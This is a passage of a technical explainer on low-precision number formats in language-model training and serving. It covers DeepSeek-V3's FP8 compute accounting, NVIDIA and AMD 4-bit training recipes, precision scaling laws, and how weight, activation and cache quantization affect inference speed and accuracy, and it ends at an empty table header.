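**14.8 × 10¹² tokens × 250 × 10⁹ FLOP per token = 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

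The running time gives the same total. Each chip sustained about 385 trillion operations a second, and 2.664 million chip-hours at that rate come to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first calculation doesn't depend on the number format, so a BF16 run with the same model and text would have needed the same number of operations.

DeepSeek expects FP8 to double the speed of matrix multiplication in theory, but a whole run gains less because some operations stay in BF16. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. With 37 billion active parameters, that accounts for 222 billion of the 250 billion operations per token. Nearly all of the other 28 billion are in attention, which DeepSeek computes in higher precision. If arithmetic took up all the running time and every operation ran at the same share of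 its peak speed, FP8 would halve the time spent on 89% of the operations and make the run 1.8 times as fast.

Real runs also spend time on conversions, memory traffic and idle waiting, so FP8 probably halves a smaller share of the time. The table shows how many chip-hours pre-training would have taken in BF16 under three assumptions, compared with the 2.66 million it took in FP8.

| Share of BF16 running time that FP8 halves | Speedup from FP8 | Chip-hours in BF16 | FLOP in either format |
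|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33× | 3.55 million | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 67% | 1.5× | 4.00 million | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 89% | 1.8× | 4.79 million | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

Network traffic can reduce the gain further. The experts are on different machines, so each token's activations have to be sent to its experts and the results sent back. DeepSeek sends the activations in FP8, at one byte per value, but returns the results in BF16, at two. Total traffic per value is therefore three bytes, compared with four if BF16 were used in both directions, a gain of only 1.33×. DeepSeek runs this communication during the computation, so the slower of the two determines the time taken. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a ratio of roughly 1:1 between computation and communication. If that ratio held for a BF16 version, communication would limit the speedup to about 1.33×. If it describes the FP8 run, which seems more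 likely, a BF16 version would have spent longer on computation than on communication, and FP8 could have delivered most of its arithmetic speedup.

FP8 activations also take half the memory of BF16 ones. Together with other memory savings, this let DeepSeek avoid tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across chips and works poorly over the H800's slow links. A BF16 run might have needed tensor parallelism, in which case FP8 saved more than the arithmetic alone suggests.

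Utilization also depends on the choice of peak. Zhao and colleagues divide 385 trillion operations a second by the BF16 peak and get 38.9%. Dividing by the FP8 peak, which is twice as high, gives 19.5% for the same run. An analyst who combined the FP8 peak with the 38.9% utilization would predict 1.33 million chip-hours for pre-training, half the true number.

### How analysts classified the gain

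In a May 2025 guest post for Epoch AI, the researcher Henry Josephson counts mixed-precision training as an algorithmic improvement. He contrasts the 2.788 million H800-hours DeepSeek used with the 30.84 million H100-hours Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also includes FP8 training among the techniques it reviews.

Josephson's post draws on a paper he co-wrote, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). The paper also calls mixed precision an algorithmic advancement, but FP8 would show no improvement on the paper's measure of progress, compute-equivalent gain. This is the compute of a baseline model divided by the compute of a more efficient model that performs equally well. Compute here is proportional to active parameters multiplied by training steps. FP8 changes neither, so its gain would be 1×.

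Sanderson and colleagues do not estimate a gain for FP8, but they apply this logic to FlashAttention, which computes attention with fewer memory accesses. They give it a compute-equivalent gain of 1× and report its speedup of 2× to 4× separately. In their test on a model with about 110 million parameters, FlashAttention cut training time from 484 to 320 minutes, while the compute-equivalent gain stayed at 1×.

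The researchers nevertheless include the time that FP8 saved in the gain they attribute to mixture-of-experts models. They estimate a gain of about 11× for DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.1 405B by comparing chip-hours (30.84 ÷ 2.788 = 11.1), and use it as the top of their range for such models. Chip-hours depend on the number format and the type of chip as well as the use of experts. They acknowledge that other algorithms and different chips affect the comparison, and they consider an estimate of 7× from another model more reliable.

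FP8 probably explains little of the 11× difference in chip-hours. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion operations per token, 9.8 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, differences in speed per chip account for a factor of only about 1.1. FP8 could have contributed a larger factor if the H800's slower links offset part of its benefit, but most of the difference in chip-hours comes from DeepSeek-V3 needing fewer operations.

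Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses a broader definition of algorithmic progress. He catalogues 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including methods that make better use of hardware. He puts low precision under "Efficiencies", his category for techniques that reduce the FLOP, memory or time of a training step. Three entries are papers on 8-bit arithmetic: a 2022 study of 8-bit formats by Noune and colleagues, *LLM.int8()* (2022) and *FP8-LM* (2023). DeepSeek's engineers cite all three as inspiration, but Barnett doesn't include an entry for their own FP8 recipe.

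Barnett marks FlashAttention as mathematically equivalent to the method it replaced, but not the 8-bit papers, because rounding to 8 bits changes the results. Developers can check an equivalent method with a few training steps, but they have to train whole models to find out whether FP8 does any harm. DeepSeek's two test models had about 2.4 and 21 billion active parameters. At six operations per active parameter per token, training both models in both formats took roughly 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total, more than twice Barnett's estimate for *FP8-LM*. His catalogue omits this compute because it has no entry for DeepSeek's FP8 recipe.

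Barnett's label suits his purpose of estimating the resources needed to develop new methods. But an analyst who treated FP8's speedup as an algorithmic gain and multiplied it by a hardware trend based on Hopper's peak FP8 throughput would count the speedup twice.

### Which parts depend on the chip

The methods in the FP8 recipe depend on the hardware to different degrees. The table compares their value on an older chip without FP8 units and on a future chip that sums FP8 products in FP32 and applies fine-grained scaling factors inside the tensor core.

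| Part of the recipe | Chip without FP8 units | Chip without Hopper's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices in FP8 | No faster arithmetic | Faster arithmetic |
| Scaling by tiles and blocks | Helps only to store and send FP8 values | Still useful, with less work for software |
| Moving partial sums to FP32 every 128 products | No use | No use |
| Storing and sending activations in FP8 | Saves memory and traffic | Saves memory and traffic |
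| Keeping optimizer averages in BF16 | Saves memory | Saves memory |

The main gain, faster matrix multiplication, requires FP8 units. Keeping attention and other sensitive parts in higher precision protects accuracy but saves no time, so it is useful only when the rest of the model runs in FP8. Other parts of the recipe would help on older chips. Sending activations to the experts in FP8 halves that traffic on any chip that can convert the numbers. DeepSeek also stores some activations in E5M6, a custom 12-bit format, and converts them before use.

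The recipe therefore gives some gain on its own, so the interaction term is smaller than the full speedup. DeepSeek trained only on Hopper, so its figures don't show how much smaller.

A format that DeepSeek rejected shows how much the hardware can matter. Zhao and colleagues designed an 8-bit logarithmic format, LogFMT, for sending activations between chips. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, it gave better training accuracy than E4M3 or E5M2. But Hopper's tensor cores can't multiply numbers in this format, and converting them during communication added 50% to 100% overhead, so DeepSeek left LogFMT out of the final model.

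The transfers to FP32 are needed only because of how Hopper adds FP8 products. DeepSeek's engineers call them "merely a compromise" and ask chip makers for more precise sums. Part of the scaling work also makes up for features Hopper lacks. The program reads activations from memory in BF16, converts them to FP8, writes them back and reads them again to multiply them. The engineers suggest that future chips convert the values as they are read from memory. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, already supports scaling factors for small groups of values in its tensor cores, so software no longer has to apply them separately.

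The idea of scaling in small groups thus carries over to newer chips, but the Hopper code that applies the scaling factors does not. The FP32 transfers resemble loss scaling, which lost most of its value once chips supported BF16. They help make an accurate FP8 run possible on Hopper, so an analyst could reasonably credit them with part of the speedup, but a developer could remove them without loss on a chip that adds in FP32.

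## Four-bit training and the price of lost precision

DeepSeek's FP8 test models stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss. Training in 4 bits leaves a larger gap, and developers had hardware for it before they had a reliable recipe. NVIDIA introduced its Blackwell chips in 2024. Their tensor cores multiply 4-bit numbers at four times the BF16 rate on the GB200 and six times on the GB300. In May 2025, Epoch AI still considered training stability at 4 bits a challenge. Four months later, NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) described what the company's engineers believe was the first successful 4-bit training of a billion-parameter model over several trillion tokens.

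### MXFP4 and NVFP4

A 4-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. Its possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. With so few values, the scaling factors matter a great deal.

In MXFP4, an open standard, each block of 32 neighbouring values shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which must be a power of two. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, each block has only 16 values, and its factor is an E4M3 number, which can fall between powers of two. NVFP4 also applies an FP32 factor to the whole tensor. Including its share of the block factor, each value takes up 4.25 bits in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4.

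Suppose the largest value in a block is 3.375. NVFP4 can store a scale factor of 0.5625, and dividing by it brings the value to exactly 6, the top of the range. The nearest factors in MXFP4 are 0.5, which gives 6.75 and exceeds the range, and 1, which leaves the value at 3.375. Developers usually choose 1, so the value rounds to 3 and no value in the block is stored as 4 or 6. A value of 0.2 in the same block becomes zero in MXFP4 and about 0.28 in NVFP4.

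Blackwell runs MXFP4 and NVFP4 at the same speed. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in each format, MXFP4's final loss was about 2.5% higher than BF16's, and NVFP4's was about 1.5% higher. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. Support for NVFP4's finer scaling factors is therefore a hardware gain that peak FLOP/s does not capture, although this evidence comes from NVIDIA, which designed NVFP4.

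### Four repairs

Without extra measures, NVIDIA's models diverged early in 4-bit training. The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines four.

The first is to keep about 15% of the linear layers, which multiply activations by a weight matrix, in BF16. Most of these are at the end of the network, where rounding causes the largest errors in the weight gradients. Attention, embeddings and master weights also stay in higher precision, as in FP8 training.

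Random Hadamard transforms shrink outliers by spreading them across a group of values. The program multiplies each group by a matrix *H* whose entries are all +1 or −1, up to a common factor. In a group of four, this turns 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, which halves the value that sets the scale. The program applies the matching transform to the other matrix in the multiplication, so the two cancel: (*AH*)(*H*ᵀ*B*) = *AB*. Random sign flips make it less likely that an outlier pattern lines up with *H* and remains after the transform. NVIDIA transforms 16 values at a time, and only when computing weight gradients.

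Stochastic rounding removes a bias from the gradients. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.2 into 2, so a thousand such gradients lose a total of 200. Stochastic rounding turns 2.2 into 3 with a probability of 20% and into 2 otherwise, so the average stays 2.2. But individual errors are larger, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters diverged when its weights or activations were rounded this way.

The last repair gives each 16-by-16 square of weights a single scaling factor, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. Without it, the forward pass scales a weight matrix along its rows and the backward pass scales it along its columns. The same weight can then round to two different numbers, and the backward pass computes gradients for a slightly different model.

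Removing any one of the four techniques worsened the loss of a 12-billion-parameter model. The random signs made no difference at 1.2 billion parameters but helped at 12 billion, so tests on small models can miss problems that appear in large ones.

### Quality after trillions of tokens

The 12-billion-parameter model mixes Transformer layers with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of using attention. NVIDIA's engineers trained it on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8. The NVFP4 loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 loss for most of training, but the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% as the learning rate fell at the end.

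| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

NVIDIA suspects that noise explains the lower programming scores, and later evidence makes this plausible. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues trained two models three times each with the same recipe. Average programming scores varied by 5.6% for one model and 6.8% for the other, more than NVIDIA's 4.8% gap between FP8 and NVFP4. Final losses varied by less than 0.07%, so a 1.5% gap in loss is almost certainly real, even though the test scores barely reflect it.

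Switching to higher precision late in training can close much of the gap. When the engineers ran the forward pass in BF16 for the last 18% of training, the gap fell from 1.5% to 0.5%, with only about 6% of all the computation in the higher precision.

NVIDIA has since used the recipe for a production model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, which the company pre-trained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate the quality loss, engineers took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The gap between these copies and the main run averaged less than 0.4%.

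This method probably understates the cost of 4-bit training. Each copy started from the 4-bit run's weights and then trained in BF16 for less than 0.4% of that run's length. For the first two copies, the gap was still growing at the end, from 0.27% to 0.33% in one and from 0.28% to 0.34% in the other. The third copy was less informative because training became unstable in both formats. Switching to BF16 did not stop the instability, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic did not cause it.

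A model released in 4-bit precision was not necessarily trained in it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes models that NVIDIA converted to NVFP4 after training. The conversion makes them cheaper to serve but does not reduce the cost of training them.

### A test on AMD chips

Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026), from Pennsylvania State University and AMD, measured speed as well as quality in *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from scratch on AMD's MI355X, which has its own 4-bit units, and counted the tokens each run needed to reach a perplexity of 3.3. Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass (for the gradients of its activations and weights). The researchers moved these multiplications from FP8 to MXFP4 in stages.

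| Multiplications in MXFP4 | Repair | Extra tokens compared with FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | None | 8–9% |
| Forward pass and activation gradients | None | 10–11% |
| All three | None | 26–27% |
| All three | Hadamard transform without random signs | 8–9% |
| All three | Hadamard transform with random signs | Target not reached |
| All three | Stochastic rounding | Target not reached |

Weight gradients are the weak point in AMD's training, whereas most of NVIDIA's loss gap came from rounding in the forward pass. A Hadamard transform helps in both cases, but random signs and stochastic rounding improved NVIDIA's training and ruined AMD's. The difference may come from MXFP4's coarser scaling factors, the choice of model, or the choice of which values to round stochastically. Cim and colleagues warn that a fix that works in one setting may fail in another.

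### Low precision as a smaller model

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed a general way to predict the cost of lost precision. A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Theirs adds the assumption that a model trained in low precision behaves like a smaller model:

**L = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E**

**N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))**

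L is the loss, N the number of parameters, N_eff the effective number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. P_w, P_a and P_kv are the numbers of bits used for weights, activations, and attention keys and values. Each γ measures how sensitive the corresponding part of the model is to rounding. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In the fit, each exponent also has a constant offset, which the published formula omits for readability.

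The researchers trained 465 models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They then checked the predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They simulated the rounding on H100s, so they measured loss but not speed. With their constants and offsets, the effective parameter count N_eff is 83% of the actual count N at 8 bits and 19% at 4 bits.

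The same percentages apply to compute. Training FLOP is proportional to N × D, and the loss depends on N_eff and D. If N_eff is 83% of N, then N_eff × D is 83% of N × D. A developer who chooses the best model size for the format can therefore reach the loss of a 16-bit run that used 83% as many FLOP. This share is the effective compute retained, and it gives a simple rule for any format:

**net gain = hardware speedup × share of effective compute retained**

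Kumar and colleagues assume that halving the number of bits doubles the speed. The table uses this rule and their fitted constants, with 16-bit training set to 1.

| Bits | Hardware speedup | Share of effective compute retained | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 2.29 | 0.75 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

The net gain peaks at about 7 bits, consistent with the paper's compute-optimal range of 7 to 8 bits. This optimum doesn't depend on the compute budget if the developer can choose the model size. For a model of fixed size, the best precision rises slowly with the amount of training. Training in 4 bits is less efficient than in 16 bits because the speedup does not make up for the lost quality. Even the GB300's sixfold speedup would give a net gain of only 1.15, less than the gain from 8-bit training.

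### Why the optimum moves

The 19% figure depends on the recipe as well as the number of bits. Kumar and colleagues used integers, gave each activation tensor a single scaling factor and applied none of NVIDIA's repairs. They also rounded only the forward pass, which avoided the damage to weight gradients that Cim and colleagues found. They present the form of the law as their finding and caution that its constants will vary between setups.

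Later studies keep the idea of an effective parameter count but change how it depends on precision. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the original law fits low-bit floating-point runs poorly, and adds the number of exponent bits, the number of mantissa bits and the block size as variables. *QuEST* (2025) replaces the exponential formula with a multiplier fitted separately for each precision and training method. With its own method, which trains stably even at 1 bit, the optimal precision moves to about 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) refits the curve for weights alone and includes the scaling factors in the bit count. None of these laws follows from an accepted theory, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the understanding of low-precision scaling as still mainly empirical.

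Short experiments are a further reason for caution. The longest runs behind the original scaling law used 26 billion tokens, but Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of 4-bit recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion, and that the weaker ones often looked better at first. An 8-billion-parameter model with every linear layer in NVFP4 diverged only after 300 billion tokens.

### Better recipes on the same chip

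The AMD experiment measured both terms of the rule. MXFP4 with the Hadamard transform ran each training step 20% faster than FP8. It needed 8.5% more tokens, so it retained 1 ÷ 1.085, or 92%, of the effective compute, and the net gain was 1.20 ÷ 1.085 = 1.11. Cim and colleagues report a similar overall speedup of 9–10%. Without the transform, the run needed 26.5% more tokens and retained 79%. If its steps were equally fast, the net gain was 1.20 ÷ 1.265 = 0.95, which made 4-bit training slower than 8-bit. On that assumption, the transform turned a 5% loss into a gain of about 10% on the same chip. An analyst who expected a gain of 2×, the ratio of 4-bit to 8-bit peaks on the GB200, would have been far too high in either case.

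NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model allows a rougher calculation against BF16. On the GB200, peak FP4 throughput is 4 times that of BF16. But if 15% of the arithmetic stays in BF16, the speedup can't exceed 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4), or 2.76, before counting attention, memory traffic and conversions. We can convert the loss gap into compute by assuming that closing each percentage point takes 36% more tokens, as it did when MXFP4 was trained to match NVFP4's loss.

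| Format and recipe | Loss gap to BF16 | Share of effective compute retained | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe | 2.5% | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe | 1.5% | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| NVFP4, Mosaic recipe | 1.2% | 0.69 | 1.9 |

Agrusa and colleagues assembled the Mosaic recipe from several earlier ones. It replaces stochastic rounding of gradients with a method that is also right on average but makes smaller errors, and it chooses the better of two scaling factors for each block of weights or activations. On a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, it narrowed the gap from about 1.17% to 0.81%. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) cut the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% by adding another fix to NVIDIA's recipe. The table assumes that Mosaic runs as fast as the older recipe, although its larger Hadamard transforms probably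 take some extra time.

By this estimate, the peak ratio of 4 overstates the gain from NVIDIA's 2025 recipe by a factor of 2.3. Eight-bit training that did the same 15% of its arithmetic in BF16 and lost no quality would also have a gain of 1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 2), or 1.7, so moving from 8 bits to 4 would have gained nothing. If the late switch to BF16 cut this model's gap to 0.5%, as it did for the 12-billion-parameter model, the net gain from the 4-bit recipe would rise to about 2.1, above the 8-bit figure.

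The weakest assumption is the conversion rate between loss and tokens, which comes from a single comparison. The choice of quality measure matters even more. The 12-billion-parameter model's test scores barely fell in NVFP4, so a developer who cared only about those scores could count nearly the full 2.76. Mosaic also shows little advantage over the older recipe in test scores, where nearly all the differences are within the noise.

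Lost precision also affects the algorithmic factor. An 8-bit recipe that preserves quality has a factor of 1 in FLOP. By the estimate above, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe for NVFP4 has a factor of 0.63, because the model needs more operations to reach the same loss. Moving to Mosaic raises the factor to 0.69, which an analyst could record as a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency. Unlike most gains measured in FLOP, this one doesn't help a developer who trains in BF16 on older chips.

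## Quantized models and the cost of serving them

A developer trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. In the training runs described so far, most of the gain from using fewer bits came from faster multiplication, which requires new chips. In serving, reading the numbers from memory often takes longer than multiplying them. Quantization reduces the amount of data to read, so it provides much of its gain on old chips too.

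### Reading prompts and generating answers

A language model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model. The model caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

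Take a model with 8 billion parameters on a chip that reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second from memory and performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly like an H100. In 16 bits, the weights take up 16 GB. The fast memory next to the arithmetic units is far too small for them, so the chip has to read them all again for every token:

**16 GB ÷ 3.3 TB/s = 4.8 milliseconds per token**

The arithmetic takes two operations per parameter, or 16 billion in total, which the chip can do in 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

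In 4 bits, the weights take up 4 GB and the chip reads them in 1.2 milliseconds, so it generates tokens four times as fast. The chip widens each weight to 16 bits after reading it and multiplies as before, so it doesn't need 4-bit arithmetic units.

Prefill, unlike decoding, is limited by arithmetic when the prompt is long. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the chip reads each weight once and uses it 8,000 times. The arithmetic takes at least 128 milliseconds and reading the weights still takes only 4.8, so smaller weights save almost no time. Units that multiply 8-bit numbers at twice the 16-bit rate could cut that minimum to 64 milliseconds. *LLM Inference Unveiled* (2024) notes that prefill is also memory-limited when the prompt is short. On this chip, that happens below about 300 tokens.

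Whether memory speed or arithmetic speed limits a program depends on how many operations it does for each byte it reads. The H100 needs about 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts decode for a single request at one or two. It adds that the H100 needs more operations per byte than the older A100, so memory speed limits more of decode on the H100.

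### Large batches

Providers usually group requests into a batch, so each pass through the model generates one token for every request. The chip reads the weights once per pass regardless of batch size, but each request adds arithmetic. The table gives the time for one pass. The last column assumes a hypothetical version of the chip with 4-bit units that run at four times the 16-bit rate, as the GB200's do.

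| Requests in the batch | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 4-bit weights and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 1.2 ms | 1.2 ms |
| 64 | 4.8 ms | 1.2 ms | 1.2 ms |
| 128 | 4.8 ms | 2.0 ms | 1.2 ms |
| 256 | 4.8 ms | 4.1 ms | 1.2 ms |
| 512 | 8.2 ms | 8.2 ms | 2.0 ms |

With up to about 75 requests at once, 4-bit weights make decode four times as fast, whether or not the chip has 4-bit arithmetic units. Beyond about 300 requests, 4-bit weights give no speedup on a chip without those units, because it reads even 16-bit weights faster than it can use them. These figures assume that the chip reaches its peak speeds and reads weights while it computes, so real thresholds will differ.

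Mixture-of-experts models stay memory-limited at much larger batch sizes. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists 384 experts, of which each token uses 8. The average expert therefore receives one token in 48, so a batch needs about 14,000 requests to give each expert an average of 300 tokens.

The table also leaves out the cache. Requests share the weights, but each has its own cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose 64 conversations each have a 16-bit cache of 0.5 GB. One pass then reads 16 GB of weights and 32 GB of cache. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits reduces the total from 48 GB to 36 GB, a speedup of 1.33×. Rounding the cache as well reduces the total to 12 GB and restores the full 4× speedup.

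### Rounding the weights

Weight-only methods leave activations in 16 bits and usually give each group of 128 weights its own scaling factor. GPTQ (2022) and AWQ (2023), the two best-known methods, both run a sample of text through the trained model to find which rounding errors matter.

GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for each error. Suppose two weights of 1.4 always multiply the same input, and the format can hold only whole numbers. Ordinary rounding turns both into 1, for a total of 2 instead of 2.8. GPTQ rounds the first to 1, adds the missing 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 1.8 to 2. The total is 3, so the error falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

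AWQ protects the weights that multiply large activations. Suppose the format can store only multiples of 0.1, and a weight of 0.14 multiplies an activation of 50. The weight rounds to 0.1 and the product is 5 instead of 7. AWQ might multiply the weight by 4 before rounding and divide the activation by 4. The weight becomes 0.56 and rounds to 0.6, the activation becomes 12.5, and the product is 7.5.

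*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on models that write out long chains of reasoning. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 48.7% on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. AWQ lowered this to 47.4% at 4 bits and 32.1% at 3 bits. GPTQ did worse than AWQ at 4 bits (46.6%) but better at 3 bits (38.1%).

### Rounding the activations as well

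A program generally has to round activations to 8 or 4 bits to use arithmetic units of that precision. Rounding activations is harder than rounding weights because a few activation channels contain most of the outliers.

LLM.int8(), from 2022, multiplies these channels in 16 bits and everything else in INT8. This preserves accuracy, but splitting and recombining the matrices takes time, so the method's main benefit was fitting large models into less memory.

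SmoothQuant, from the same year, scales down large activations and scales up the weights to compensate. If one activation channel reaches 80 and the others stay near 0.3, INT8 with a single scaling factor has steps of about 0.63, so 0.3 rounds to zero. SmoothQuant might divide the large channel by 16 and multiply the matching weights by 16, which leaves the products unchanged. The largest activation is then 5, the steps shrink to 0.04, and 0.3 becomes 0.31. The weights can absorb the change because they vary less to begin with. All the multiplications can then run on INT8 units, which the A100 already had.

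FP8 handles outliers better than INT8 because its steps are finer near zero, but only newer chips can multiply FP8 numbers directly. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) ran their weight-only quantized models on A100s but needed H100s for FP8, which the A100 does not support.

Four-bit activations reduce accuracy more. Liu and colleagues rounded the weights, activations and cache of their smallest model to 4-bit integers. Its average accuracy fell from 48.7% to 38.4% even with FlatQuant, the best method they tried at this setting. FlatQuant learns transforms that spread outliers across channels, much as the Hadamard transforms in 4-bit training do.

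NVFP4 still loses some accuracy, despite its small blocks. *Gradient-Guided Hardware-Native MIXFP4* (Chen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this loss by choosing between two sets of 4-bit values, one evenly spaced and one denser near zero. Choosing separately for each block of 16 weights helps accuracy, but Blackwell's matrix instructions can't switch that often, and simple rules for choosing lose most of their benefit when applied to larger tiles. The researchers therefore trained the choice for tiles of 16 by 64 weights. This closed an average of 42.5% of the perplexity gap between NVFP4 and BF16 over six models, and slowed matrix multiplication by about 2%. Part of the accuracy loss in 4-bit serving therefore depends on what the chip's instructions allow.

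### Rounding the cache

Outliers in the cached keys tend to stay in the same channels from one token to the next. KVQuant gives each of these channels its own scaling factor. Liu and colleagues tested a simplified version on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model scored 94.6% on the mathematics test MATH-500 in BF16 and 91.2% with the cache in 3 bits. With QuaRot, which rotates the values to spread outliers and scales them token by token, the same model scored only 1.8% at 4 bits. Liu and colleagues still recommend QuaRot for caches overall, so a developer has to test each combination of model and method.

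Reading a smaller cache takes less time on any chip, but the chip also has to convert what it reads. The program in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) still reads an NVFP4 cache at 79–86% of the H100's peak memory speed with eight or more requests. At 80% of peak speed, reading a cache with 4.5 bits per value is 2.8 times as fast as reading a 16-bit cache at peak speed.

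On the H200, which has faster memory but the same arithmetic units, the program reaches only 67–75% of the peak on long conversations. MXFP4 takes up 6% fewer bytes than NVFP4 but is no faster, so the limit is computation rather than memory. Older software does worse, using two to six times as many instructions as the chip can run in the time available.

Blackwell's 4-bit units don't need the conversion. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) uses them for attention and puts their speed at two to three times that of FP8. But a program that uses them for all of attention also has to round the new token's query and the attention probabilities to 4 bits, whereas a chip without 4-bit units can keep both in 16 bits.

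### Accuracy on long texts and hard problems

Early studies of quantization mostly used short questions, on which 4-bit models lost little accuracy. Mekala and colleagues tested five models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and with tasks that require long answers. The table gives the average loss relative to BF16 over all tasks and models.

| Method | Bits for weights | Bits for activations | Average loss, percentage points |
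|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 and GPTQ | 8 | 8 (FP8), 16 (GPTQ) | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| AWQ | 4 | 16 | 1.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 16 | 2.7 |
| BNB-nf4 | 4 | 16 | 6.9 |

The paper is inconsistent about which of the two 8-bit methods lost 0.2 points and which lost 0.8. BNB-nf4 comes from the bitsandbytes library and rounds weights without using sample text. It is the default 4-bit method in some popular serving software, so many users may have chosen the least accurate option without knowing it.

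Results varied widely around these averages. The losses from 4-bit methods grew with prompt length, and at 128,000 tokens the average loss on retrieval tasks was as high as 23%. Losses were also larger in languages other than English. On one multilingual retrieval test, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with BNB-nf4, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size, gained 0.6. FP8 was nearly lossless on most tasks but lost 1.8 points on a test of writing stories to detailed instructions.

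Long reasoning carries a similar risk, because an early mistake can make every later step wrong. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) finds that quantized models make earlier and simpler mistakes in mathematics, including errors in basic arithmetic. In Liu and colleagues' tests, quantization reduced accuracy by up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on school mathematics. Models that learned to reason by imitating a stronger model tolerated quantization better than one trained by reinforcement learning.

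A quantized model can also generate more text before it answers, which raises the cost of each answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports little change in length with 8-bit quantization or 4-bit weight-only quantization, but in one test with 3-bit weights, the reasoning was 32% longer than in BF16. A chip reads 3-bit weights at most 1.33 times as fast as 4-bit ones, so the longer reasoning would cancel the whole saving from going from 4 bits to 3. Across 28 combinations of model and quantization method, those that lost the most accuracy also tended to generate the most text.

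A fair estimate of the gain therefore has to use the cost per correct answer, because the cost per token can be misleading. By that measure, 4-bit weights still do well if the model is large enough. Liu and colleagues found that a larger quantized model gives a better combination of accuracy and speed than a smaller one in BF16.

### Models released in 4 bits

The methods above mostly quantize a finished model. Quantization-aware training instead adapts the model to rounding during the last stages of training. As in low-precision training, the program rounds a copy of the FP32 master weights for each forward pass, here to the serving format. In the backward pass, it computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened and applies them to the master weights. Training gradually finds weights that work well after rounding. The same approach works for activations. *QATFactory* (2026), a software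 framework for quantization-aware training, tracks the largest activation in each layer during training and exports the resulting scaling factor with the model.

Several developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, now release the quantized version as the standard one.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Format of the expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|
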